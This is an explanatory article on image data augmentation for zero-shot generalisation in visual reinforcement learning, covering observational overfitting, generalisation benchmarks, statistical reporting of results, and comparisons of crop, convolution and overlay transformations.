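# Data augmentation for generalisation in reinforcement learning: methods, and what they achieve when the environment changes

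## Why agents trained on images fail when the picture changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents, including robots, observe their task only through camera images. Such an agent can perform well in the scene where it trained, then fail after someone repaints the table, moves a lamp or changes the background. A common remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images already collected. How well it works depends on how and what these agents learn from images.

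### The parts of an agent that learns from images

The state is the full description of the task at one moment. For a robot arm pushing a cube, it includes the positions and speeds of the arm and the cube. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. An agent with a camera receives an observation, the image, instead of the state. The image leaves out some information, such as how fast the cube is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual workaround, frame stacking, in which the agent receives the last few images together. Below, "observation" means this stack when a method uses one.

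The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Most of the methods in this field train two networks. The policy, or actor, maps an observation to an action. The critic estimates Q(o, a), the expected return after taking action a on observation o. At each step, the agent stores the observation o, the action a, the reward r and the next observation o′ in a replay buffer. The networks train on random batches from this buffer, so they learn partly from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy.

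Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, give the critic's loss in its standard form, which in the notation used here is:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a,r,o')\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\psi}(o',a')-Q_{\theta}(o,a)\Big)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the replay buffer and θ denotes the critic's weights. The first two terms inside the bracket, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\psi}(o',a')$, form the learning target, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next observation. Training changes θ to move the critic's prediction towards this target. The estimate in the target comes from a second copy of the critic, with weights ψ, which follows the first copy slowly to keep the target stable. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus,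 2020), ψ moves 1% of the way towards θ at each update. When actions are continuous, as with motor commands, a program cannot check every a′ to find the maximum, so the actor proposes an action instead. Most robot and control experiments in this field build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses an actor in this way and also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

The actor and the critic often share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a feature vector. If the encoder's features mix the cube with the wallpaper, both the actor and the critic have to work from those mixed features. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced soft data augmentation (SODA), which trains the encoder on altered images while the policy learns from clean ones.

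### Observational overfitting

A reward doesn't indicate which part of the image mattered. If a shadow always falls in the same place when the robot is doing well, the shadow predicts reward as reliably as the robot's posture does, so the agent may learn to rely on either. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent comes to depend on properties of the observation that have nothing to do with how the task works.

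*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* opens with an example from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Agents were trained on 47 levels, with reward for horizontal progress, and tested on 11 levels they had not seen. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character progresses. The timer runs as the character advances, and the background slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

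Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the same level to which they trained the ordinary agents. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the training reward. The clouds, another cue, were still visible, and the unseen levels also had new layouts, which are a separate difficulty.

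Hansen and Wang saw a similar problem in simulated control tasks, where agents trained without strong augmentation tended to rely on visual features such as shadows, which may accompany reward in the training scene but be missing from the test scene. They conjectured that observational overfitting caused the large drop in scores when video replaced the entire background, but did not isolate it as the cause.

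To study the problem apart from changes of layout, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only its appearance. If s is the state and k numbers the scene, the observation is

$$o=h\big(f(s),\,g_k(s)\big)$$

where f produces the useful features, the same in every scene, $g_k$ produces features peculiar to scene k, and h combines the two into an image. An agent that reads only f performs equally well everywhere. An agent that reads $g_k$ may fail as soon as k changes.

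A policy can be optimal in the scene it was trained on and still do worse in others. Song and colleagues showed this with the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Their agent received 100 values that encoded the state the same way in every scene and 1,000 that encoded it differently in each. Within one scene, a policy can control the system equally well with any division of weight between the two sets. Infinitely many policies are therefore equally good in training, but only the one that ignores the 1,000 scene-specific values is best across all scenes. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent does not remove the weight on those values. In the full problem, the loss of performance in new scenes grew roughly with the square root of the number of scene-specific values. The test is harsh because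 a real background seldom encodes the state completely, but an image does have far more pixels than the task has variables. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the general problem to supervised learning, in that many policies may fit the observed data but few capture the mechanism behind it.

The choice of network also mattered. In one test the agent saw only scene-specific features, so it could succeed only by memorising each scene. A small convolutional network memorised 30 scenes but not 50. A second design, with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), memorised two but not five, and a larger version of it could not memorise even two. The networks with more parameters therefore memorised less, which Song and colleagues attributed to the residual connections. Changing the architecture did not remove the problem,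 however. When they trained 16 network designs on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, 13 reached a training score of 10.0 but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on the test. CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so these scores cannot be attributed to observational overfitting alone.

### Zero-shot generalisation and the generalisation gap

Zero-shot generalisation is how well an agent performs in changed conditions without further training in them. To measure this, researchers freeze the policy, change the conditions and measure the return. The generalisation gap is the return in the training conditions minus the return in the changed ones.

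In Hansen and Wang's robot task, a simulated arm has 50 time steps to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. It earns 1 for each step with the cube on the disc, less a small penalty that grows with the distance between them. An SAC agent averaged 14.5 in the training scene, 7.2 when the colours changed at random and 0.9 when video played in the background. The camera, lighting and texture also varied in the last two tests. Each score is an average of five runs, with standard deviations between 3.4 and 6.0, so the first decimal place means little.

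An agent with a small gap between its training score and its score in changed conditions can still have a poor policy. Hansen and Wang also trained an agent with domain randomisation, in which the simulator changes the colours during training. It scored 9.3 in the training scene and 7.8 with random colours, a gap of only 1.5. But 7.8 is hardly better than the ordinary agent's 7.2, given the spread between runs. The gap shrank mostly because the agent did worse in the training scene. Comparisons therefore need to report the score in the changed conditions as well as the gap.

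Papers also differ in how they measure the generalisation gap. Song and colleagues drew a set of training scenes at random from a distribution, and compared the average return on that set with the average over the whole distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two sets of conditions that may have little in common. Most experiments on image augmentation make the second kind of comparison, with the agent trained in one fixed scene and tested in many others. In the first kind, collecting more training scenes narrows the gap because the test scenes come from the same distribution. With only one training scene, nothing guarantees this, and Hansen, Su and Wang note that generalising to unseen environments is in general not feasible without some assumption about how they relate to the training environment.

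Ma and colleagues assume that what an image shows can be divided into the state and a context, which covers everything that does not bear on the decision. In their driving example, the context includes the style of the buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking beside the road. Including the pedestrians is debatable, since one may step into the road. Someone has to decide what counts as irrelevant, and the agent will be trained according to that decision even if it is wrong.

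### The invariance condition

In the linear example, training on a single scene could not distinguish the useful features from the useless ones. Training on more scenes can, because the useful features stay the same while the others change. Building or simulating those scenes takes effort and may not be practical for a robot in a real room. Augmentation produces substitutes for them from images the agent has already stored.

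Let t be a transformation of an image, such as a shift of a few pixels or a change of colour, and let Q\* be the true value under the best possible policy, as opposed to a network's estimate of it. The transformation is safe to use if

$$Q^{*}(o,a)=Q^{*}(t(o),a)\quad\text{for every observation } o \text{ and every action } a.$$

Kostrikov and colleagues call a transformation optimality-invariant if altering the image changes neither the best action nor the value of any action. When this condition holds, a record in the replay buffer stays correct after the transformed image t(o) replaces the original o, so one stored observation yields many training examples. For instance, they padded each 84 × 84 image by four pixels on every side and cut out a new 84 × 84 window at random. The window can take nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, which gives 81 versions of each image. These versions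 add evidence that the exact position of the picture does not matter, but they are not independent pieces of experience, since all of them show the same moment, followed by the same action and reward.

An augmentation must leave the correct action and the reward unchanged, and whether it does depends on the task. Image classifiers can train on flipped pictures because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-to-right flip. But if the image shows a pole balancing on a cart, flipping it makes a pole that was falling left appear to fall right, and the stored action, a push to the left, is now wrong. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that flips and rotations would not preserve the reward in many reinforcement learning tasks. Ma and colleagues point out that cropping suits the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of test tasks, because the robot sits in the middle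 of the frame and the crop removes only background. In a pushing task, a crop that cut off the cube would break the condition.

A transformation can satisfy the condition and still fail to prepare the agent for the change it will meet. Pixel shifts, for example, satisfy the condition in most control tasks but do not prepare an agent for a new wall colour. Hansen, Su and Wang treat the change at test time as another transformation, whose settings are unknown in advance, so augmentation should help if the range of alterations in training is wide enough to overlap with those settings. Ma and colleagues distinguish small alterations, which preserve the value of each action but add little variety, from strong ones, which add variety but risk hiding something the agent needs. If a photograph blended over the scene obscures the cube, t(o) no longer contains the information that o did, and the two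 observations should not be given the same value.

A network may give different estimates for an image and its altered copy even when the alteration is irrelevant to the task. Hansen and colleagues trained agents with small random shifts, then compared the critic's estimates before and after altering the same images. The estimates changed a lot when the images were blended with other pictures or put through random convolution, which passes the image through a randomly initialised filter layer. They also changed somewhat when the images were shifted, even though the agents had seen such shifts throughout training.

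### Why this is harder than in image classification

Altering a labelled training photograph leaves its label unchanged, but altering the critic's next observation can change its learning target, because the target includes the critic's own estimate for that observation. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimate for the clean next observation is 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If blending in a photograph lowers the estimate to 40, the target falls to 40.6, although nothing in the task has changed. Another photograph gives another target, so the critic trains towards shifting values, and the resulting errors pass into the slow copy that supplies later targets. Hansen and colleagues identify this variance in the target as a main cause of instability under augmentation, and warn that it can make learning diverge.

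An agent's training data also depend on its own actions, whereas a classifier's mistakes have no effect on which photographs come next. If strong augmentation slows learning, the agent behaves badly for longer and fills its replay buffer with records of that behaviour. The data are also limited and repetitive. Kostrikov and colleagues put the usual amount at 10,000 to 100,000 steps from a few hundred attempts at the task, with strong correlation between samples. They found that SAC without augmentation did worse as they enlarged the encoder from about 220,000 parameters to 2.4 million, even though the scene never changed. With random shifts, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well. Scarce data can thus cause overfitting even when the background stays the same, and weak augmentation can reduce it.

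Strong augmentation can lower an agent's return even in the scene it was trained in. Hansen and Wang trained a SAC agent on a cube-pushing task, directly on images altered by random convolution. Its average return in the unchanged training scene was 0.2, compared with 14.5 for the agent trained without the augmentation. A third agent, which learned from images blended with unrelated photographs, scored 15.8 in the same scene and 13.5 when the colours were randomised.

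## Defining the expected change and setting up the test

The cube-pushing results show that the choice of augmentation matters, but the right choice depends on what will change in the environment between training and use. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat zero-shot generalisation as a class of problems and argue that a method that helps in some settings could do harm in others.

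Fixing the test before training also reduces selection bias. Someone who has already seen the results can pick the conditions, checkpoint or settings that make a method look best, often without meaning to. Writing down the test conditions, the number of training runs and the lowest acceptable score in advance removes most of that freedom.

### Five kinds of change

The robot arm that pushes a yellow cube onto a red disc can meet five kinds of change:

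- **Photometric:** someone fits a warmer lamp above the table, so the colours change but every object keeps its place in the image.
- **Geometric:** someone knocks the camera, so the picture tilts and slides.
- **Layout:** someone leaves a box between the cube and the disc.
- **Dynamics:** the cube is heavier than the one used in training, so the same push moves it less.
- **Goal:** the cube now has to go to a blue disc instead of the red one.

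The correct motor command stays the same under the new lamp or the tilted camera, because the arm, the cube and the disc have not moved. It may change if there is a box in the way, a heavier cube or a new target, so the old action cannot simply be kept.

Moving the camera also changes the perspective and may hide the cube behind the gripper, whereas rotating a stored image only rearranges its existing pixels. A test plan should therefore list camera movements and geometric image transformations separately.

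The plan also needs to state how large each change is and when it happens. A camera may be misaligned by two degrees or twenty, and it may stay still during an attempt or shake throughout. Kirk and colleagues also distinguish test values within the training range from values outside it, and changes to one factor from changes to several at once.

### What the main benchmarks change

Hansen and Wang released the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB) together with SODA. The benchmark uses five simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agent trains for 500,000 steps in one scene whose appearance is fixed, then is tested under four conditions. In color_easy and color_hard, the simulator randomises the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body. In video_easy, a video replaces only the sky, and in video_hard it replaces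 the whole background. The camera, the physics and the task stay the same.

The video_hard condition is much harder than video_easy. On the walking task, where the maximum return is 1,000, an agent trained with only random crops averaged 606 in video_easy and 56 in video_hard. A claim of robustness to video backgrounds is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the condition.

Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argued that benchmarks of this sort had missed failures under geometric changes. Their extension, DMC-GB2, has six tasks and 12 test sets. Six sets make photometric changes (colours, videos or both), and six make geometric changes (rotating the image, shifting it or both). Each type of change has an easy and a hard version.

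In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) moved the simulated camera, changed object colours and put videos in the background, while keeping the physics the same. Each change has a difficulty setting. At a camera difficulty of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the camera can swing or roll by up to 18 degrees and stand at 0.9 to 1.3 times its original distance. Changes can stay constant through an attempt or vary from frame to frame. The best agents trained in the unmodified scene lost half their score when camera difficulty reached 0.2 or colour difficulty reached 0.6. A new background halved their score when it made up less than a tenth of a blend with the original.

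The suite's standard "easy" and "medium" settings apply all three changes together, and the agents train with those changes present. Scores from these settings are therefore not comparable with scores from DMControl-GB, where agents train in a single clean scene. For one agent, moderate camera movement alone left 84% of the return, colour changes 93% and moving backgrounds 83%. If the effects were independent, about 65% would remain when all three were combined, but only 33% did. Tests should therefore apply each change alone, to find the cause of a failure, and then all of them together, because a robot may meet them together.

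Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels, covers changes of layout. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The agent usually trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in the easy version, and is then tested on the full range of levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap. The layout, artwork and object positions all change between levels, so researchers cannot tell from a low score which change caused it. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated levels with factors that researchers can control individually.

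In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticised the three earlier benchmarks. They found DMControl-GB and the Distracting Control Suite too narrow, and Procgen's images and simple controls too far from real applications. They also warned that researchers competing on these benchmarks risk overfitting to them. RL-ViGen covers table-top manipulation, locomotion, driving, indoor navigation and control of a robotic hand. The changes it tests include appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body.

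Yuan and colleagues ran eight algorithms in shared code, and no method did best in every setting. PIE-G, which uses an image encoder pretrained on photographs, did best in indoor navigation with new appearances and lighting. SRM, which removes random frequencies from the image, did best at driving in changed weather and light. SGQN, which trains the agent to concentrate on the pixels that matter most to its decisions, did best with large camera changes in the hand tasks but poorly in indoor navigation. None of the methods handled new road structures or a different robot arm well. The road result is hard to interpret because the agents trained on highways and were tested on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts in hard rain at sunset, so the test probably measured a change of weather as well as layout.

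| Benchmark | Photometric | Geometric | Layout | Dynamics | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl-GB | Colours, video backgrounds | No | No | No | No |
| DMC-GB2 | Colours, video backgrounds, both together | Rotated and shifted images | No | No | No |
| Distracting Control Suite | Colours, video backgrounds | Camera angle, roll and distance | No | No | No |
| Procgen | Artwork, changed together with the level | No separate test | New levels | No separate test | No |
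| RL-ViGen | Colours, lighting, video backgrounds | Camera angle, distance and field of view | Driving and indoor navigation only | Different robot bodies, except in indoor navigation | No |

The goal column is empty, and Kirk and colleagues list changes to the reward function among the areas that need new benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus, a later benchmark for pretrained robot models, also varies the written instruction.

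Published evidence covers even less than the table suggests. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) note in *VIGOR* that most earlier work tested only changes in background colour and background video. They used the RL-ViGen procedure with seven kinds of visual distraction.

### Reporting results for each kind of change

A single average over all test conditions can hide a complete failure in some of them. For example, Almuzairee and colleagues trained two agents on the finger-spin task, in which a simulated finger has to keep a hinged object turning. Both agents used the same mixture of photometric and geometric augmentations. One learned through SVEA, the method from Hansen, Su and Wang's 2021 paper, in which the critic learns from augmented images but the actor learns only from clean ones. In the other agent, both networks learned from augmented images throughout. The scores are averages over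 five training runs, and the two means are calculated here from the rows above them.

| Test condition | SVEA | All inputs augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, easy | 924 | 693 |
| Colours, hard | 802 | 661 |
| Video, easy | 774 | 654 |
| Video, hard | 263 | 234 |
| **Mean, photometric** | **691** | **561** |
| Rotation, easy | 148 | 618 |
| Rotation, hard | 75 | 603 |
| Shift, easy | 386 | 772 |
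| Shift, hard | 13 | 573 |
| Rotation and shift, easy | 3 | 381 |
| Rotation and shift, hard | 0 | 155 |
| **Mean, geometric** | **104** | **517** |

An assessor who ran only the first four tests, the DMControl-GB conditions, would choose SVEA, which averages 691 on them. The agent would then fail almost completely if the picture were both rotated and shifted. Even within the first four tests, SVEA scores only 263 with a full video background, far below its average.

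Finger-spin is an extreme case. Across all six tasks, SVEA averaged 527 under photometric changes and 232 under geometric ones, where the agent with all inputs augmented averaged 217. SVEA's overall average of 380 depends on the mix of tests. With ten photometric test sets and two geometric ones, the same SVEA agent would have averaged 478 if its average for each type of change stayed the same.

Each of these results should be reported with the return in the training scene, because a small generalisation gap can come from poor training. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random has a gap of zero.

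A high training return on its own is also weak evidence of generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the levels came in random order, the agents performed as if they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Stone and colleagues found that the agent with the higher training score could do worse once the scenes changed. In the unmodified scenes, an agent built on the SAC learning algorithm averaged 836 and one built on QT-Opt averaged 820. In the suite's easy setting with static changes, the SAC agent averaged 182 and the QT-Opt agent 317.

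Stone and colleagues also included a lower bound, an agent whose camera faced away from the task. In the medium setting with moving distractions, the ordinary agents barely did better than this blind agent. Without that comparison, a score of about 100 might look like partial success.

### Runs, averages and intervals

Training the same method twice gives two different policies, because the initial weights, the exploration and the order of the data all involve chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single random seed an anecdote. With n independent runs whose scores have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. In the training scene of the cube-pushing task, the agent trained directly on blended photographs scored 1.3 higher on average than the plain SAC agent. Each agent was trained five times, and the scores had standard deviations of 7.3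 and 5.2. The standard errors are therefore about 3.3 and 2.3, so the difference is no evidence that either method is better.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much this matters by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most papers use between three and ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median score across games, a common summary, needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became acceptable. They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which needs fewer. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores from all tasks and runs, rescaled if the tasks use different units, and sorts them. The IQM is the average of the middle half. For K scores in ascending order, with K divisible by four:

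$$\text{IQM}=\frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=K/4+1}^{3K/4}x_{(i)}$$

With four tasks and five runs of each, there are 20 scores, and the IQM averages the ten in the middle.

The IQM can differ greatly from the mean. On robot manipulation tasks with visual distractions, Park and colleagues report a mean of 40.2 for TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, but an IQM of only 1.7. The typical result was close to zero, and a minority of good results raised the mean. On the DeepMind Control tasks, their own method, VIGOR, had a higher IQM (856.9) than mean (777.6), because the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of results.

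That lowest quarter may matter most for robustness. If a test covers four kinds of change equally and one of them makes every run fail, all the failures can fall in the quarter that the IQM discards. It is safer to calculate the IQM separately for each kind of change and to report the worst condition as well. A performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, also shows the failures. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses such profiles to check whether one method stays ahead of another at every threshold.

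Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving a stratified bootstrap interval with each average. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes how to construct one:

1. For each task, draw runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original experiment.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from the drawn runs.
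3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The sample should consist of whole training runs, not single attempts at the task. A hundred attempts by one trained policy give a good estimate of how that policy performs, but little evidence of whether training again would produce another as good. For someone about to install a particular policy on a robot, however, many attempts by that policy are the right evidence.

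The bootstrap does not make up for having very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but notes that it generally needs more data to give tight intervals, and that an interval based on Student's t-distribution can do better when its assumptions hold.

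Testing many conditions also raises the chance of finding a false difference. If a researcher compares two equally good methods on 12 independent test sets, each with a 5% chance of a false difference, the chance of at least one is 46%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting the intervals for the number of comparisons. Naming the most important conditions in advance also helps, since it leaves fewer comparisons to correct for.

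### How a test can flatter a method

A method may score well because the images it trained on resemble those in the test. Random overlay blends photographs of natural scenes into the observation, and the video tests put natural scenes behind the agent. Random convolution mainly changes colours and textures. Hansen and Wang trained SODA with each augmentation and tested both versions in video_easy, where the average score over the five tasks was 583 with convolution and 810 with overlay. They suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, which would favour overlay in this test.

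Resemblance between the augmentation and the test change does not fully explain the results, though. SODA with overlay averaged 826 in color_hard, although blended photographs look little like recoloured scenes. Training on the test conditions may not be enough either. In the cube-pushing task, the domain-randomised agent had trained on the same distribution of colours that the test used, yet it did worse than the agent trained directly on blended photographs.

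The match between training and test is closer in DMC-GB2. Almuzairee and colleagues trained with strong augmentations that used shifts, rotations, random convolution and random overlay, and they also combined shifts with rotations and convolution with overlay. The test sets use shifts, rotations, colours and videos, and also combine shifts with rotations and colours with videos. High scores on these sets indicate that an agent can handle changes its designers foresaw, but are weaker evidence that it can handle other changes. Almuzairee and colleagues also tested on the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera moves, and their method again outperformed those they compared it with.

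A researcher can reduce the problem by reserving for testing at least one kind of change that no training augmentation imitates, or by replacing the augmentation with a different one and repeating the test. Park and colleagues replaced the augmentation and report that VIGOR still generalised well, which suggests that its results do not depend on the overlay augmentation matching the video tests. Stone and colleagues took their unseen backgrounds from a separate set of videos. As they added training videos, scores on the unseen backgrounds rose and then levelled off, so performance on familiar backgrounds did not reliably predict performance on new ones.

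Choosing settings on the test set can inflate scores even when the training and test images have nothing in common. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, each with a true average score of 600 and a standard deviation of 60 between runs. If scores are normally distributed and each setting is run once, the highest of the ten scores will be about 692 on average. If each setting is run five times, the highest mean will be about 641. The extra points come from chance and will disappear when someone trains the agent again.

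Agarwal and colleagues measured a closely related effect on Atari games, where some papers reported the highest evaluation score reached at any point in training instead of the score at the end. The choice of procedure changed the results by more than the real difference between the methods. For example, CURL had appeared to beat an older agent called DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it scored far higher than CURL's reported results. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on video backgrounds would introduce the same bias, although the Atari experiments did not involve a change of scene.

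The usual protection is to divide the changed conditions into two groups before training starts. The researcher tunes the method on one group of colours, videos and camera positions, fixes all the settings, and then tests the final checkpoint once on the other group. Stone and colleagues avoided tuning by using each method's published settings. Where tuning is necessary, the report should give the number of settings tried, so that readers can judge how much of the best score may be luck.

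## Choosing the image transformation

Once the expected change is defined, the next choice is a transformation that resembles it without hiding anything the task depends on.

### How the common transformations work

The same transformation has to apply to every frame in a stacked observation. If each frame were shifted separately, a cube at rest would seem to jump, and the agent would misjudge its speed. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared ten transformations in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (RAD). They drew new random settings for each observation in a training batch and applied those settings to every frame in its stack.

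A random crop cuts a smaller window out of the image at a random position. In RAD's control tasks, the simulator renders 100 × 100 pixels and the crop keeps 84 × 84, which removes 16 rows and 16 columns. A random translation places the whole image at a random position inside a larger black frame, so no part of the image is lost. The four-pixel random shift that Kostrikov and colleagues used removes at most four rows and four columns. Rotation turns the image about its centre. RAD uses rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, whereas a knocked camera would tilt the image much less.

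Colour jitter adds random noise to the hue, saturation and brightness of the image. Random convolution replaces each colour value with a randomly weighted sum of the values around it (27 values for a 3 × 3 filter and three colour channels). The same weights apply across the whole image, so a plain red disc becomes a disc of another colour, with its outline in the same place. Each new draw of weights gives a different set of colours.

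Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated photograph e:

$$t(o)=(1-a)\,o+a\,e$$

Here a is the photograph's share, between 0 and 1. If a pixel has the value 200 in the observation and 40 in the photograph, and a = 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120. Blending can also erase or reverse faint contrasts. If the cube has the value 200 and the table beside it 180, while the photograph has 40 over the cube and 80 over the table, the blended values at a = 0.5 are 120 and 130, so the cube is now darker than the table. The survey by Ma and colleagues applies the weight to the observation instead, so a published setting of 0.3 can mean a = 0.7 in the formula above.

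Cutout covers a random rectangle of the image with black, and a variant called cutout-color fills it with a random colour. In RAD's code, the rectangle's sides are between 4 and 24 pixels long. On Procgen's 64 × 64 images, the largest rectangle hides 14% of the picture.

All these transformations leave the stored action and reward as they were. Mixture regularisation (mixreg), from Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, blends two of the agent's own observations and also blends their learning signals:

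$$\tilde{o}=\lambda\,o_i+(1-\lambda)\,o_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda\,y_i+(1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The signal y can be a reward or a value, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the two images have values of 10 and 2, the blended image gets the value 7.6. Actions such as "jump" and "move left" cannot be blended, so training uses the action from the image that makes up more of the blend.

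A blend of two game levels may not show a situation that can occur in the game, so the value assigned to it is only a guess. Even so, on six Procgen games, agents trained with mixreg on 500 levels did better on unseen levels than agents trained without augmentation using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In some games, blending the images but not the training signals brought no improvement.

### What the comparisons found

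Laskin and colleagues first looked for the transformation that made agents learn fastest. On the walking task from the DeepMind Control Suite, they tried six transformations alone and in pairs, and a random crop on its own did best by a wide margin. After 500,000 steps, SAC's average score was 918 with crops and 42 without augmentation. A crop both hides the edges of the image and moves its contents, and when they tested these effects separately, nearly all the gain came from the movement. On some tasks, moving the image within a frame only two pixels larger was enough. The scene never changed in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about robustness.

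Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of a Procgen game and tested them on unseen levels. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Game | None | Crop | Cutout-color | Colour jitter | Random convolution | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 | 15.7 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

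Crops raised the BigFish score by more than half, while random convolution cut it to about a quarter. No transformation helped in Jumper, where new levels have new maps, and altering an old image does not produce a new map. When agents trained on half of CoinRun's visual themes and were tested on the other half, random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-color all did better than crops.

Results from three games may not hold in others. Wang and colleagues tested crops, cutout-color and random convolution from RAD on their six games. All three did worse than mixreg, and in some games they did worse than no augmentation.

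In *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Hwang (2025) made a more recent comparison on DMControl-GB, training SAC three times on each of five tasks.

| Augmentation | Colours, easy | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 717 | 635 | 485 | 136 |
| Flip | 675 | 612 | 472 | 159 |
| Rotation | 533 | 431 | 295 | 97 |
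| Cutout | 597 | 530 | 462 | 143 |
| Random convolution | 863 | 852 | 652 | 238 |
| Overlay | 797 | 771 | 716 | 351 |

Random convolution did best when the colours changed, and overlay did best when the background changed, as their effects on the image would suggest. Rotation lowered every score, but none of these tests tilted the picture, so the table cannot show whether rotation would help when the camera is tilted.

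A different task can favour another transformation. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark in which agents solve sliding-tile puzzles from images, combines grayscale conversion with channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue values, based on preliminary experiments.

### How strong and how varied the alteration should be

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Better with Less*, studied the properties that make a transformation speed up learning. They measured its strength by its "hardness", which compares two returns for a policy trained without augmentation:

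$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{return on clean images}}{\text{return on altered images}}$$

The hardness of an image transformation is a policy's score on clean images divided by its score on transformed ones. A policy that scores 800 on clean images and 400 on transformed ones gives a hardness of 2, and a hardness of 1 means the transformation doesn't change the score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs for each setting. The agents' scores fell steeply as hardness rose, and beyond a certain point they were lower than without augmentation.

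They also varied the randomness of the alterations while keeping the average hardness constant. A moderate range of strengths worked best, since a very wide range includes some very hard images. Giving the image more freedom in where it could move helped consistently, but adding more types of transformation did not. They tried three standard ways of combining two transformations: applying one after the other, blending the two results, and picking one at random for each update. None did better than using the same transformations individually.

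These findings led to two new techniques. Random PadResize adds a random border on each side of the image and shrinks the result to the original size, which moves and rescales the contents without cutting anything off. Cycling Augmentation (CycAug) alternates between PadResize and random shifts every 100,000 steps. After 1.5 million frames, CycAug averaged 655 over 12 control tasks, compared with 589 for PadResize alone and 548 for DrQ-v2, an agent that uses random shifts. In a driving simulator, the average return after 100,000 steps was 143 with CycAug and 100 with shifts.

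All of this concerns learning speed in the training conditions. Overlay counts as hard because an agent that has never seen a forest behind the robot will do badly on images with a forest blended in, yet practice on such images may be what the agent needs. *Learning Better with Less* indicates how much a strong alteration slows learning, but not how much it helps when the scene changes.

### When a transformation teaches the wrong thing

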